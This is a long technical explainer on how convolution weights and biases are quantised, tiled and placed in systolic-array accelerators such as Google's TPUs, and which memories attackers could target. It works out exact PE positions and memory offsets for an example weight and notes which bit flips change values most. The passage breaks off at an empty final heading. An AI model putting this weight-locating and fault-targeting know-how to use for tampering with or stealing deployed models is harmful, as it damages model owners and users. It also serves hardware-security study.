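# How Neural-Network Weights and Biases Are Mapped onto Systolic-Array Accelerators, and Which Memory Locations Attackers Target

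## Background: convolution layers, accelerators and attackers

A neural-network accelerator is a chip that performs a neural network's multiplications and additions faster and with less energy than a general-purpose processor. A trained network is mostly a very long list of numbers set during training. Nearly all of them are weights, which the chip multiplies by input values, and the rest are biases, which it adds to the results. During inference, when the network is in use, the chip applies the same weights and biases to every new input.

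An attacker who copies a network's weights and biases gets a working copy of a product that may have cost a great deal to train, and one who alters the right values can make the network give wrong answers. Both attacks require access to the values, which pass through several memories on an accelerator before they are used in arithmetic. These memories vary by design. Two well-documented designs are Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), a data-centre chip, and Eyeriss, a research chip from MIT. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the first TPU, and the tutorial *DNN Accelerator Architectures* (Emer, Sze and Chen, 2017) presents Eyeriss. Google released the seventh TPU generation, Ironwood, in November 2025, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026).

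### What a convolution layer computes

A convolutional network processes an image in layers. Each layer takes in a feature map, which is a stack of two-dimensional grids called channels, and produces another. For the first layer of an image network the channels are usually the red, green and blue values of the pixels. The layer slides a small filter of weights across the input, and at each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products, and adds a bias:

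```
out[m][y][x] = b[m] + Σ_c Σ_r Σ_s  w[m][c][r][s] × in[c][y+r][x+s]
```

The formula has four tensors, a tensor being an array of numbers with any number of dimensions.

| Symbol | Tensor | Indices | Size in an example layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| `in` | input feature map | c = input channel, then row and column | 64 × 58 × 58 |
| `w` | weights | m = output channel, c = input channel, r and s = row and column within the filter | 128 × 64 × 3 × 3 |
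| `b` | biases | m = output channel | 128 |
| `out` | output feature map | m = output channel, y and x = row and column | 128 × 56 × 56 |

*Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (Sze, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives a slightly longer version of this formula, with one more index for processing several images at once and a stride for moving the filter more than one step at a time. With one image and a stride of one, it becomes the formula above. After the sum, the layer usually applies a simple non-linear function, most commonly ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The result is the input of the next layer.

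The example layer has 73,728 weights and only 128 biases. Each output value needs 64 × 3 × 3 = 576 multiplications, and there are 401,408 output values, so the layer performs about 231 million multiply-add operations on one image. It uses each weight 3,136 times, once for each position in the 56 × 56 output grid, and adds each bias to 3,136 outputs.

A fully connected layer is a convolution layer whose filter is as large as the input. The filter for each output channel fits in only one position, so each weight is used once per input. The large matrix multiplications in language models are of this kind.

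### Numbers in eight bits

Networks train in floating point, but many accelerators run them on small integers, because these take less memory and much simpler circuits. Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, set out a widely used scheme for this conversion, which engineers call quantisation. A stored integer q stands for a real number according to the rule

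real value = scale × (q − zero point)

where all the values in one array share the same scale and zero point. With a scale of 0.02 and a zero point of 0, for instance, the integer 50 stands for 1.0. The zero point is the integer that stands for exactly zero, and the scheme needs one because layers often pad the edges of a feature map with zeros.

Most hardware represents signed integers in two's complement. In an 8-bit number, the lowest seven bits are worth 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and the top bit is worth −128. If the bits are numbered from 0, starting with the lowest, flipping bit b changes the integer by 2^b, up or down. For example, flipping bit 0 of 00000101 changes it from 5 to 4, while flipping bit 7 changes it from 5 to −123. The real weight changes by 2^b times the scale. The same rule applies to unsigned integers, which Jacob and colleagues used in their implementation, except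 that setting the top bit raises the value by 128 instead of lowering it.

The sums need more bits than the inputs. A product of two 8-bit integers can fill 16 bits, and the example layer adds up 576 of them. The worst-case total is 576 × 128 × 128, or about 9.4 million, which takes 25 bits with the sign. A 32-bit accumulator, which stores the partial sums, can add about 131,000 worst-case products without overflowing. Jacob and colleagues store the biases as 32-bit integers in the same scale as the accumulator, so that the hardware can add them in directly. They also wanted the extra precision because the layer adds each bias to many outputs, and a rounding error in it would shift all of them in the same direction.

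When a sum is complete, the hardware multiplies it by a constant to bring it back to the 8-bit scale, rounds it, and clamps it to the range from 0 to 255. The clamp limits some kinds of damage, because the activation that leaves the layer is at most 255 however large the error in the accumulator.

The 2^b rule does not apply to floating point, which is now common in inference too. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026) describes the shift. The first TPU used 8-bit integers, the second generation introduced a 16-bit floating-point format called bfloat16, and recent models such as DeepSeek v3 and Llama 4 use 8-bit floating point for both training and inference. A floating-point number has a sign bit, an exponent field and a significand field. Flipping bit k of the exponent field multiplies or divides an ordinary value by 2 to the power 2^k. For the top exponent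 bit of bfloat16, the factor is 2^128, so a weight of 0.5 becomes about 1.7 × 10^38. In the usual 8-bit format for weights, which has four exponent bits, the factor for the top bit is 256.

Narrower formats limit how much an error can change a single value, but they make more values depend on shared data. In Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, a stored value lies between −6 and 6 whatever its bits are. But each block of 16 values shares an 8-bit scale factor, and an error in that factor changes the whole block.

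### Systolic arrays

The multiplications in a layer are independent, so a chip can do thousands of them at once if it can deliver the operands. A systolic array does this with a grid of processing elements (PEs) that pass data to their neighbours every clock cycle. Each PE has a multiplier, an adder and a little storage. H. T. Kung and Charles Leiserson described such arrays in the late 1970s. The name comes from systole, the heart contraction that pumps blood through the body.

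For example, a chain of three PEs might hold the weights 2, −1 and 3 and receive the inputs 4, 5 and 1. At the first tick, the first PE multiplies 2 by 4 and passes on 8. At the second tick, the next PE adds −1 × 5 and passes on 3. At the third tick, the last PE adds 3 × 1, and the finished sum, 6, leaves the chain. The partial sum never returns to memory between steps, and the first PE starts on the next set of inputs before this sum is finished. In this arrangement, or dataflow, the weights stay in place while the partial sums move. Other dataflows keep the partial sums or whole filter rows in place.

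Jouppi (2025) explains in *Architectures for the AI Era* why Google chose this structure. In an ordinary processor, most of the energy of a matrix multiplication goes into control logic and reading memories and registers, and little goes into arithmetic. A 256 × 256 array has 65,536 PEs with almost no control logic, and it uses each fetched value more than 100 times. According to Jouppi, this reduces overhead energy per operation more than tenfold.

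Eyeriss belongs to the same broad family but is not strictly a systolic array. It has 168 PEs, and an on-chip network can send one value to several of them at once.

### Why accelerators have layers of memory

Each multiply-add reads three values (a weight, an activation and the partial sum so far) and writes one, the new partial sum. AlexNet, an image network from 2012 with 61 million weights, performs 724 million multiply-adds. Emer and colleagues calculate that this would take 2,896 million DRAM accesses if all four values went through off-chip DRAM every time, but only 61 million, about one per weight, with as much data reuse as possible on the chip.

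The energy involved is large. Lemieux and Overton list energy figures for 7-nanometre chips. An 8-bit multiplication uses 0.07 picojoules and a 32-bit addition uses 0.03, so one multiply-add uses about 0.1 picojoules. Their memory figures are for 64-bit accesses, each of which fetches eight 8-bit values.

| Source of the value | Energy per 64-bit access | Energy per 8-bit value | Compared with one multiply-add |
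|---|---|---|---|
| Small on-chip memory (8 KiB) | 7.5 pJ | 0.9 pJ | 9 times |
| HBM2, stacked DRAM in the same package | 350 pJ | 44 pJ | 440 times |
| DDR3/4, ordinary DRAM | 1,300 pJ | 163 pJ | 1,600 times |

The energy gap between arithmetic and memory access has widened over time. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) compares the 45-nanometre and 7-nanometre generations and finds that arithmetic came to use about a third as much energy, while an access to ordinary DRAM stayed at around 1,300 picojoules. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has improved somewhat. The newer HBM3e takes 3.44 picojoules per bit, a figure that *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a new inference chip, uses to check its energy model. That is 220 picojoules for 64 bits, still more than two thousand times the energy of a multiply-add.

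So designers put smaller memories that use less energy per access between the DRAM and the arithmetic. Off-chip memory holds the whole model, an on-chip SRAM buffer holds the part in use, and scratchpads or registers inside the PEs hold the few values that the next operations need. In the comparison by Emer and colleagues, on an older 65-nanometre process, reading a PE's own registers uses about as much energy as one multiply-add. Taking a value from a neighbouring PE uses about twice that energy, accessing the on-chip buffer six times, and accessing DRAM 200 times.

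An attacker might find a weight in any of these memories. Reuse saves energy, but it also means that a wrong value the chip fetches once goes into many products.

How much an accelerator can reuse the data it loads depends on the network. Patel and Singh explain that when a language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the chip is not serving several users together, it uses each weight it loads only once per step. The chip then has to stream the weights from off-chip memory (DRAM) at every step, so an error in the DRAM copy is loaded again each time.

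### Who attacks, and from where

Security engineers distinguish three kinds of harm. An attack on confidentiality reads something secret, such as the weights or a patient's scan. An attack on integrity alters data or computations so that the output is wrong. An attack on availability slows or stops the system, which could be dangerous in a self-driving car that needs timely answers.

Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, classify attackers by how much of the hardware its owner can still trust.

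**An attacker who reaches only the off-chip parts** has to target the DRAM or the bus that connects it to the accelerator. With physical access, the attacker can chill the memory to preserve its contents and read it after a restart, or probe the bus to watch and change the traffic. Software can also flip bits in DRAM without physical access by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows, an attack called Rowhammer. HBM is a borderline case because it sits in the same package as the processor. This puts the bus out of a probe's reach, so some security analyses of GPUs treat HBM as trusted. However, the packaging protects the bus better than the memory cells, which are still DRAM.

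**An attacker with access to the chip** can measure its power use or electromagnetic radiation to infer what it is computing, or disturb its voltage or clock to cause errors. Most of these attacks require physical access, but some work remotely, for example when a cloud provider lets several customers share one reprogrammable chip and the attacker's circuit is next to the victim's.

**An attacker who alters the design** adds a malicious circuit, called a hardware Trojan, before the chip reaches its owner. Attackers can do this because chip companies buy circuit blocks from third parties and send their designs to outside foundries. A Trojan can do all three kinds of harm: leak data, corrupt results or drain a battery.

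This classification leaves out the accelerator's host computer. An attacker who takes over the host's operating system may be able to read the model there, without any of the above. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and treat it as a separate part of the problem.

They also argue that accelerators are in several ways harder to attack than the encryption chips on which researchers developed many of these techniques. A network has millions of weights, whereas an encryption key has 128 or 256 bits. Hundreds or thousands of PEs run at once, so their power signals overlap, and the timing hardly varies with the data. A network also usually tolerates small random errors, unlike a key, where one wrong bit ruins everything that depends on it. An attacker who wants to do damage with few flips therefore has to choose them well. This often requires full knowledge of the model, which not every attacker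 has.

Inference hardware is vulnerable to changes in its weights because it only reads them and reuses them for every request, so an undetected change can affect every later answer. Training hardware can often recover from such a change because it keeps updating its weights.

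## How a convolution layer is unrolled onto a systolic array

A systolic array multiplies two-dimensional matrices, but the weights of a convolution layer form a four-dimensional tensor. Before the layer can run, software has to flatten the weights into a matrix and cut it into tiles that fit the array. The array then loads one tile at a time, with one weight in each PE. Anyone who knows the rules for these steps can work out which PE will hold a given weight, and when.

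The example in this section is a layer with 64 input channels, 128 filters of 3 × 3 and a 28 × 28 output. With a stride of 1 and a one-pixel border of zeros around the input (a padding of 1), the input is also 28 × 28. The layer has 73,728 weights, as many as the example in the background section, but a smaller image, and it needs 28 × 28 × 128 × 576 = 57,802,752 multiplications per image. The layer runs on a 256 × 256 weight-stationary array with 8-bit weights, like the one in the first TPU.

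### From a four-dimensional tensor to a matrix

The 576 products in an output value can be added in any order, so software can merge the indices for input channel (c), filter row (r) and filter column (s) into one:

k = c·9 + r·3 + s

The new index k runs from 0 to 575. Each filter becomes a column of 576 numbers, and the 128 filters side by side make a 576 × 128 matrix.

The input also becomes a matrix, through a rearrangement called im2col, short for "image to column". Each row holds the 576 input values under the filter at one output position, in the same order as the weights. The layer has 28 × 28 = 784 output positions, so the input matrix is 784 × 576. Multiplying it by the weight matrix gives a 784 × 128 matrix, with one row per output position and one column per output channel.

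Im2col only changes the order of the weights, but it makes the input much larger. Neighbouring filter positions overlap, so most input values appear in nine different rows, and 50,176 values become 451,584. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing and Demystifying the Implicit Convolution Algorithm on Commercial Matrix-Multiplication Accelerators*, measured the effects on an Nvidia V100 GPU. The feature maps of the image network VGG16 grew from 35 to 312 megabytes. Across several networks, convolution with explicit im2col was on average 28% slower than Nvidia's own method, which avoids building the matrix.

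The alternative is implicit im2col. The hardware never stores the large matrix, and instead calculates where each value lies in the original feature map at the moment the array needs it. For row p and column k of the input matrix, the calculation is:

```
y = floor(p / 28)     x = p mod 28
c = floor(k / 9)      r = floor((k mod 9) / 3)     s = k mod 3
value = in[c][y + r − 1][x + s − 1], or 0 if that lies outside the image
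```

For p = 147 and k = 365, this gives y = 5, x = 7, c = 40, r = 1 and s = 2, so the array receives the value at row 5, column 8 of channel 40. The padding zeros do not have to be stored in memory either. *BP-Im2col* (2022) uses the same idea for training. Its address generator works through virtual matrices, filters out the zeros, and fetches the pixels stored in memory.

Gemmini, an open-source accelerator generator from the University of California, Berkeley, can do im2col on the host processor or in an optional hardware block. Genc, Kim and colleagues (2019) found in *Gemmini* that a larger host processor doubled the speed on image networks when the host did im2col, but that the choice of host mattered far less with the hardware block. A host that does im2col writes the expanded feature map to memory, which then holds several copies of most activations. The weight matrix has one copy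 of each weight under either method.

### From the matrix to tiles

The weight matrix has 576 rows and the array has 256, so the compiler cuts the matrix into three tiles of 256, 256 and 64 rows. The 128 columns fit side by side. The place of a weight follows from k and its output channel m:

tile = floor(k / 256), row = k mod 256, column = m

For example, with all indices starting at zero, the weight at m = 10, c = 40, r = 1 and s = 2 has k = 40 × 9 + 1 × 3 + 2 = 365. It is therefore in tile 1, the second of the three, at row 109 and column 10. If a layer had more than 256 filters, the compiler would split the columns in the same way.

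This layer fills only 37.5% of the array on average, because the two taller tiles each occupy half of the PEs and the short one occupies an eighth. Other layers, such as the depthwise layers of mobile networks, fill much less. Each depthwise filter covers only one input channel, and *Eyeriss v2* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2018) points out that arrays of this type then have too few channels to spread across their PEs.

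Each column of the weight matrix runs through all three tiles, so every output is the sum of three partial sums, covering products 0 to 255, products 256 to 511, and the last 64 products. The accumulators below the array add the partial sums together.

### From tiles to PEs, cycle by cycle

Weights enter the array from the top and shift down one row per cycle, so a full tile takes 256 cycles to load. According to Jouppi and colleagues, the first TPU's array has room for two tiles and loads the next tile while it computes with the current one.

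The activations then stream in from the left. In each column, partial sums move down past fixed weights, as in the chain of three PEs in the background section. Every cycle, each PE also passes its activation to the right, where the next column multiplies it by a weight from another filter.

A partial sum takes one cycle to move down each row, so each row's activation has to arrive one cycle later than the activation for the row above. *DiP* (2024), which proposes an array without this stagger, explains that arrays usually delay the inputs with queues of different lengths and realign the outputs with a matching set of queues. If the first activation enters in cycle 0, the PE in row i and column j works on output position p in cycle p + i + j, so the work crosses the array as a diagonal wave.

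The example weight, at row 109 and column 10, thus starts work in cycle 119:

| Cycle | Output position (y, x) | Value that the weight multiplies |
|---|---|---|
| 119 | (0, 0) | channel 40, row 0, column 1 |
| 120 | (0, 1) | channel 40, row 0, column 2 |
| 146 | (0, 27) | 0, from the padding |
| 147 | (1, 0) | channel 40, row 1, column 1 |
| 902 | (27, 27) | 0, from the padding |

The PE holding this weight does 784 multiplications in 784 consecutive cycles, 28 of them by padding zeros because the weight lies on the right edge of the filter. After each multiplication, the partial sum passes through another 146 PEs before it leaves the bottom of the column.

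The wave takes time to cross the array. *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array* (2018) gives 2N + B cycles for B input rows on an N × N array, or 1,296 cycles for one tile of this layer. Most of the extra time disappears when the tiles follow one another directly. Jouppi and colleagues explain that new weights take effect just as the first data of the next block reaches them, so B input rows take only B cycles once the pipeline is full. The whole layer then takes about 3 × 784 = 2,352 cycles, or 3.4 microseconds at the first TPU's 700 MHz clock speed.

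In that time the same PE holds several weights in turn. During the pass for tile 0, the PE at row 109 and column 10 holds the weight with k = 109, which belongs to input channel 12. During the pass for tile 1, it holds the example weight. It does no useful work during the pass for tile 2, which has only 64 rows. The PE then receives weights from the next layer. Running AlexNet once, with its 61 million weights, on an array of this size loads an average of about 930 weights into each PE.

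A PE holds a particular weight only temporarily. The example weight is in use in its PE for about 1.1 microseconds per image and spends the rest of the time in memory. Unlike a change in memory, a change to the copy in the PE affects one pass at most, but a permanently faulty PE affects every weight that passes through it.

### Dataflows as loop orders

The array described so far is weight-stationary. To compare it with the alternatives, it helps to write the matrix multiplication as three nested loops:

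```
for p in 0..783:              output position
    for m in 0..127:          output channel
        for k in 0..575:      place within the filter
            out[p][m] += input[p][k] × weight[k][m]
```

The loops can go in any order because each order adds up the same products. Integer results are identical as long as the accumulator does not overflow, but floating-point results may differ slightly because of rounding. In *Introduction to Dataflow for Deep Learning Accelerator Design*, Pellauer, Kwon and Krishna use this choice of order to explain what a dataflow is. The value that changes most slowly is called stationary. In the order above, with k innermost, the output stays the same for 576 steps while the weight changes at every step, so the dataflow is output-stationary. With p innermost, one weight stays for 784 steps while the output changes, so the dataflow is weight-stationary.

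An array runs some of the loops in space, with a PE for each value of the index, and only the rest in time. Genc (2024), in *Enabling Full-Stack DNN Accelerator Design and Evaluation on Synthesizable Hardware*, discusses a scheme that defines a dataflow by which loops the hardware spreads out in this way. For the worked layer on the weight-stationary array, the loops become:

```
for tile in 0..2:                              load this tile's weights
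    for p in 0..783:                           one input row per cycle
        in parallel, for every row and every m:
            k = tile × 256 + row
            out[p][m] += input[p][k] × weight[k][m]
```

"In parallel" allows for the stagger of the wave, and the last tile has only rows 0 to 63.

In an output-stationary array, each PE computes one complete output value. *SCALE-Sim* (Samajdar, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) simulates a version in which the PEs in one column compute neighbouring positions of the same output channel, and each column handles a different channel. Activations still enter from the left, but the weights now enter from the top and keep moving. The layer in the worked example has 784 output positions, so a 256-row array needs four passes, three with 256 positions and one with 16.

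| | Weight-stationary | Output-stationary |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the PE | one weight, for 784 cycles | one partial sum, for 576 cycles |
| Moves right | activations | activations |
| Moves down | partial sums | weights |
| Passes for the layer | 3, one per tile of weights | 4, one per block of output positions |
| Path of the example weight | enters once and stops in one PE | enters four times and travels down column 10 |
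| Cycles, without start-up | 2,352 | 2,304 |

The running times are almost the same, so the choice depends on memory and chip area. Samajdar and colleagues note that the weight-stationary array needs fewer memory banks to feed it, but has to keep partial sums for many outputs at once. The output-stationary array keeps its partial sums in the PEs and must move them out at the end. For an 8-bit network, Genc explains, moving them out requires either 32-bit wires between the PEs or extra circuits in each PE to shrink the sums to 8 bits, and both take up chip area.

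In the output-stationary array, no PE holds the example weight for more than a cycle at a time, so someone looking for it can use the address rule to find a column and a time, but not a fixed row. A Gemmini PE with a few extra selector circuits supports both dataflows, and software picks one at run time.

Papers use the dataflow names less consistently than the table suggests. The 2017 tutorial by Emer and colleagues classifies the TPU as "no local reuse", meaning that its PEs have no storage of their own. The survey *Hardware and Software Optimizations for Accelerating Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls it weight-stationary, which better fits the description by Jouppi and colleagues because the weights stay in the array. The label "TPU-like" doesn't reliably indicate a weight-stationary design either, since the accelerator in *BP-Im2col* has that name but holds the inputs in place. Nvidia's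 tensor cores follow a similar systolic scheme, according to *A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* (2019), but both matrices move through the array. Eyeriss uses a row-stationary dataflow, which a later section covers.

### What the compiler decides

The rule k = c·9 + r·3 + s is one of several conventions. A compiler could also make the channel the fastest-changing index, with k = (r·3 + s)·64 + c. The example weight then has k = 360 and sits in row 104 instead of row 109. Zhou and colleagues explain that the result is the same as long as the compiler reorders the input matrix to match. The tiles can also be processed in any order, because the accumulators only add their three partial sums.

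Zhou and colleagues argue that Google's second TPU uses yet another scheme, which handles the filter one position at a time. The weights for r = 0 and s = 0 form one small matrix of input channels by output channels, the weights for r = 0 and s = 1 form another, and so on. On the 256-row array, this scheme would split the worked layer into nine tiles of 64 rows, with the example weight in tile 5 at row 40. Each input channel always goes to the same row of PEs, so each row can have its own simple memory. However, layers with few channels leave most rows idle. For example, a first layer with three colour channels would use 3 of the 128 rows in the second TPU's array. The timings suggest that Google's software therefore packs several filter positions into one tile where there is room, or two for a layer with 64 channels.

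Google had not published this mapping, and Zhou and colleagues call parts of their account an educated guess. Their evidence is indirect but fairly strong. A simulator built on these assumptions predicted convolution times on the real chip with an average error of about 5%. The TPU also kept its speed when the filter moved in larger steps, as expected under their scheme, whereas the GPU lost 30% at a stride of 2 and 60% at a stride of 4. Outsiders can therefore learn a good deal about an unpublished mapping from timing alone.

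The order of the weights in memory is decided separately from their place in the array. OpenXLA's *Shapes and layout*, part of the documentation for Google's TPU compiler, XLA, states that the order of a tensor's dimensions implies nothing about its order in memory. A separate record sets the memory layout. Users of JAX, a Google library for numerical computing, can let the compiler choose the layout with the AUTO setting described in JAX's *Device-local array layout control*.

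Hardware makers publish different layouts. Nvidia's open accelerator design, NVDLA, requires software to arrange the weights beforehand. NVDLA's *In-memory data formats* prescribes groups of 32 filters for 8-bit weights, with the channels in blocks of up to 64. Within a group, the channel within the block changes fastest, followed by the filter, column, row and block. The example weight is at filter position 1 × 3 + 2 = 5, in filter 10, at channel 40, so its offset is (5 × 32 + 10) × 64 + 40 = 10,920 bytes from the start of the tensor. Huawei's *Data Layout Formats* describes FRACTAL_Z, a format for its Ascend processors that uses blocks of 16 filters by 32 channels for 8-bit data.

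| Order of the weights in memory | Offset of the example weight, in bytes |
|---|---|
| Filter, channel, row, column (slowest to fastest) | 6,125 |
| Row, column, channel, filter | 46,090 |
| NVDLA, direct convolution | 10,920 |
| Huawei, FRACTAL_Z | 57,672 |
| Tile by tile, each padded to 256 columns | 93,450 |

The top two rows show plain orders in which a model file might store the tensor. The bottom row illustrates how a compiler might arrange it for the 256 × 256 array if it stored each tile row by row and filled the unused columns with zeros.

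XLA also uses tiles in memory. OpenXLA's *Tiled layout* gives the example of a 3 × 5 array stored in 2 × 2 tiles. The compiler first pads the array to 4 × 6, so its 15 values take up 24 places. It then finds each value with the same arithmetic as the address rule, dividing the index by the tile size to get the tile and using the remainder as the position inside it. The value at row 2, column 3 is at offset 17 in this layout, instead of offset 13 in plain row order. These memory tiles suit the chip's vector registers and may differ from the tiles that go into the matrix array.

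In all these layouts, the layer's shape and the layout rules are enough to find a weight, unless the weights are compressed. NVDLA can leave out zero weights, pack the rest together, and keep a one-bit mark for every weight to show which ones are missing. A weight's address then depends on how many zeros come before it, so finding it requires the values of other weights, or at least the marks. Choosing tile sizes at run time has a similar effect. Gemmini calculates them from the layer's dimensions and the hardware's size, so two chips may tile the same model differently.

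Software usually keeps a layout once it has chosen it. The first TPU's driver compiles a model the first time it runs, puts the data in the TPU's order and writes the weights to the accelerator's memory. Later runs reuse that copy. An attacker who has the model file but does not know the layout would therefore miss the intended weight. On NVDLA, for example, byte 6,125 of this tensor holds a weight from filter 31, not the example weight. An attacker who copies the raw memory also has to reverse the layout before the stolen weights work in another system. The layout is weak protection where the vendor documents the format, since anyone can then do the calculation above. That calculation gives only an offset within the tensor, so an attacker also needs the tensor's starting address.

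## Where the data sits in a TPU-style accelerator

The first TPU, which Google put into service in 2015, keeps weights, feature maps and partial sums in separate memories. Weights pass through the host computer's memory, a DRAM on the accelerator card and a short on-chip queue before reaching the array. Feature maps move back and forth between a large on-chip buffer and the accumulators, and never enter the card's DRAM. Google has published less about its later TPUs, so the first is still the best guide to the path data takes.

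### From the host to Weight Memory

The first TPU is a card that plugs into an ordinary server over PCIe, the standard connection for expansion cards. The servers that Jouppi and colleagues tested had four TPUs and 256 GiB of host memory. A model starts in that memory, and a driver on the host prepares it for the TPU.

The driver has two parts. A small kernel driver, inside the operating system, handles only memory management and interrupts. The user-space driver, which runs with the privileges of an ordinary program, does the compiling and reordering described in the previous section. It then writes the reordered weights, called the weight image, to the card. An attacker who took over the user-space driver could change weights before they reached the accelerator, which would then store the altered values with valid check bits.

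The weight image goes into Weight Memory, 8 GiB of DDR3 DRAM on the card. The six Google applications in the paper have between 5 million and 100 million weights each. At one byte per weight, Weight Memory has room for about 85 of the largest models, and Google intended it to hold many active models at once. Inference only reads the weights, so they stay there until the driver replaces them or the card loses power, which is longer than they stay anywhere else on the accelerator.

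### From Weight Memory into the array

The TPU copies weights onto the chip one tile at a time. Each tile is 256 × 256 bytes, or 64 KiB. It goes first into the Weight FIFO, a first-in, first-out queue with room for four tiles. The array holds two more, the tile in use and the next one.

The time a tile spends in the queue depends on whether the DRAM or the array is slower. Weight Memory delivers 34 GB per second, so loading one tile takes 1.9 microseconds, or about 1,350 clock cycles. In the previous section's example, the array uses each of the layer's three tiles for 784 cycles per image. The layer's running time of 2,352 cycles assumes that the tiles are already in the queue when the layer starts. If they had to come straight from DRAM, loading them would take about 4,050 cycles, and the array would be idle for about 40% of that time. If the array processed two images at once, it would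 use each tile for 1,568 cycles, which is long enough for the DRAM to load the next one.

In four of the six applications in Google's data centres, the array spent between 44% and 62% of its cycles waiting for weights from memory. These four were all fully connected or recurrent networks. The server groups requests into batches and sends a whole batch through the array before changing the tile, so that each load of weights serves many requests. One of the fully connected networks ran in batches of 200, so a wrong weight in the array could affect 200 answers, even though that copy of the weight exists for only a few microseconds.

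According to Jouppi and colleagues, the first TPU processes a convolution one filter position per pass. Zhou and colleagues inferred the same scheme for the second TPU. The layer in the worked example would then need nine passes, but the first TPU uses "a number of techniques" to reduce the passes for layers with few channels. Packing four filter positions of 64 channels each into a tile would bring the number back to three. Jouppi and colleagues do not describe the techniques, so the exact row of a given weight remains uncertain.

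### Feature maps and partial sums

The Unified Buffer stores feature maps in 24 MiB of SRAM, which takes up almost a third of the chip. A direct memory access (DMA) controller copies the network's input into the buffer from host memory. In the worked layer, the input feature map takes 50,176 bytes and the output takes 100,352. The input must stay in the buffer until the array has finished using it, and the output must stay until the next layer has used it.

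Google made the buffer large enough that feature maps do not overflow into DRAM in normal operation. With an improved storage allocator, the software that assigns space in the buffer, the six applications need between 1.5 and 13.9 MiB. For the first 18 months, before Google had finished the improved allocator, the TPU used the full 24 MiB.

The accumulators below the array hold another 4 MiB, in 4,096 rows of 256 values, each 32 bits wide. The array delivers one row of partial sums per cycle. The worked layer needs 784 rows, one for each output position, and uses half the columns. The array writes each partial sum during the first tile's pass and adds to it during the other two passes. At full speed, a partial sum stays in the accumulators for about 1,568 cycles, or 2.2 microseconds, between the first write and the last addition. The TPU then applies the non-linear function and writes the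 results to the Unified Buffer. The bias has to be added before that function, and a later section covers where.

The designers based the number of accumulator rows on the speed of the DRAM. The array needs about 1,350 rows of work per tile to stay busy while the next tile loads. The designers rounded this up to 2,048, then doubled it to 4,096 so that the array can fill one half of the accumulators while the chip empties the other.

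### The instruction stream

The first TPU does not fetch its own program. The host sends instructions over PCIe into a buffer on the chip, and these decide which data the TPU moves and where. It has about a dozen instructions, of which five do most of the work:

| Instruction | Takes data from | Puts data in |
|---|---|---|
| Read_Host_Memory | host memory | Unified Buffer |
| Read_Weights | Weight Memory | Weight FIFO |
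| MatrixMultiply/Convolve | Unified Buffer, and the weights in the array | accumulators |
| Activate | accumulators | Unified Buffer |
| Write_Host_Memory | Unified Buffer | host memory |

None of the five instructions writes to Weight Memory. A matrix instruction has 12 bytes: three for an address in the Unified Buffer, two for an address in the accumulators, four for the length, and three for the operation code and flags. One instruction can keep the array busy for thousands of cycles. The worked layer might need only three matrix instructions, one per tile, so 36 bytes would specify nearly 58 million multiplications.

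A wrong address in one of these instructions would make the array multiply the right weights by the wrong activations, or store the sums in the wrong place. Checking the stored weights would not reveal the error, because they would be intact. The address fields also have more bits than they need. If an address counts 256-byte rows, the width of the chip's internal paths, the Unified Buffer needs 17 bits and the field has 24. Jouppi and colleagues describe no check for addresses outside the buffer.

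The matrix instruction uses the next weight tile in the queue and contains no weight address, so the match between weights and activations depends on the order of the instructions. One missing or repeated Read_Weights instruction would pair later multiplications with the wrong tiles. The driver keeps the compiled program for later requests, so a change to that copy would last as long as a change to the weight image.

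### Error correction in the first TPU

Jouppi and colleagues mention memory protection only when they explain which machines they compared with the TPU. They required at least SECDED (single-error correction, double-error detection) on internal SRAM and external DRAM, as the TPU has. With SECDED, the hardware can correct one wrong bit in a stored word and detect two. The host server also met this requirement.

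This statement does not list the SRAMs it covers, although the Unified Buffer is surely one. It may not apply to the weights in the array, which are probably in registers inside the PEs, not in SRAM. The paper also describes no encryption of the weights and no check on who wrote them. Error correction can't provide either, for reasons given in the section on protection.

### HBM and on-chip memory in current TPUs

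Starting with the second generation, Google used HBM instead of the DDR3, and the HBM holds feature maps and other working data as well as weights. The eighth generation, which Google announced in April 2026, has two chips, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives their memory sizes and speeds.

| | First TPU | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
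|---|---|---|---|
| Off-chip memory | 8 GiB DDR3 | 216 GB HBM | 288 GB HBM |
| Off-chip bandwidth | 34 GB/s | 6,528 GB/s | 8,601 GB/s |
| Time to read all of it once | 253 ms | 33 ms | 33 ms |
| On-chip SRAM | 28 MiB | 128 MB | 384 MB |

The 28 MiB covers both the Unified Buffer and the accumulators. The inference chip has more HBM and SRAM because inference needs more of both per unit of computing power, according to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). In November 2026, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed both chips as "coming soon", and the newest generally available generation was the seventh, Ironwood.

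Data can now reach the off-chip memory by more routes. The sixth-generation chip, Trillium, still connects to its host over PCIe, as Google Cloud documents. On the TPU 8t, network cards and some storage systems can exchange data directly with the HBM, without going through the host's processor or memory. Google has also released TPU Sync, a program that moves data from HBM to host memory and, experimentally, to shared storage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*. A defender of the first TPU could concentrate on the host and its driver, but in a TPU 8t system the network cards and storage need protection too.

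Software decides what goes into a TPU's on-chip memory, which Google now calls Vmem, whereas an ordinary processor's hardware automatically keeps recently used data in caches. TPUs have worked this way since the first generation, whose on-chip memory was called the Unified Buffer. On the fourth generation, the XLA compiler chose what stayed in a shared on-chip memory called CMEM, according to *Google TPU 09 Memory and Numerics*, a page on a personal website. Programmers can also make some of these choices themselves by writing routines in Pallas, Google's language for such code. An engineer or attacker with a copy of the compiled program therefore has a good guide to what the SRAM holds at a given moment.

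### What the larger SRAM holds

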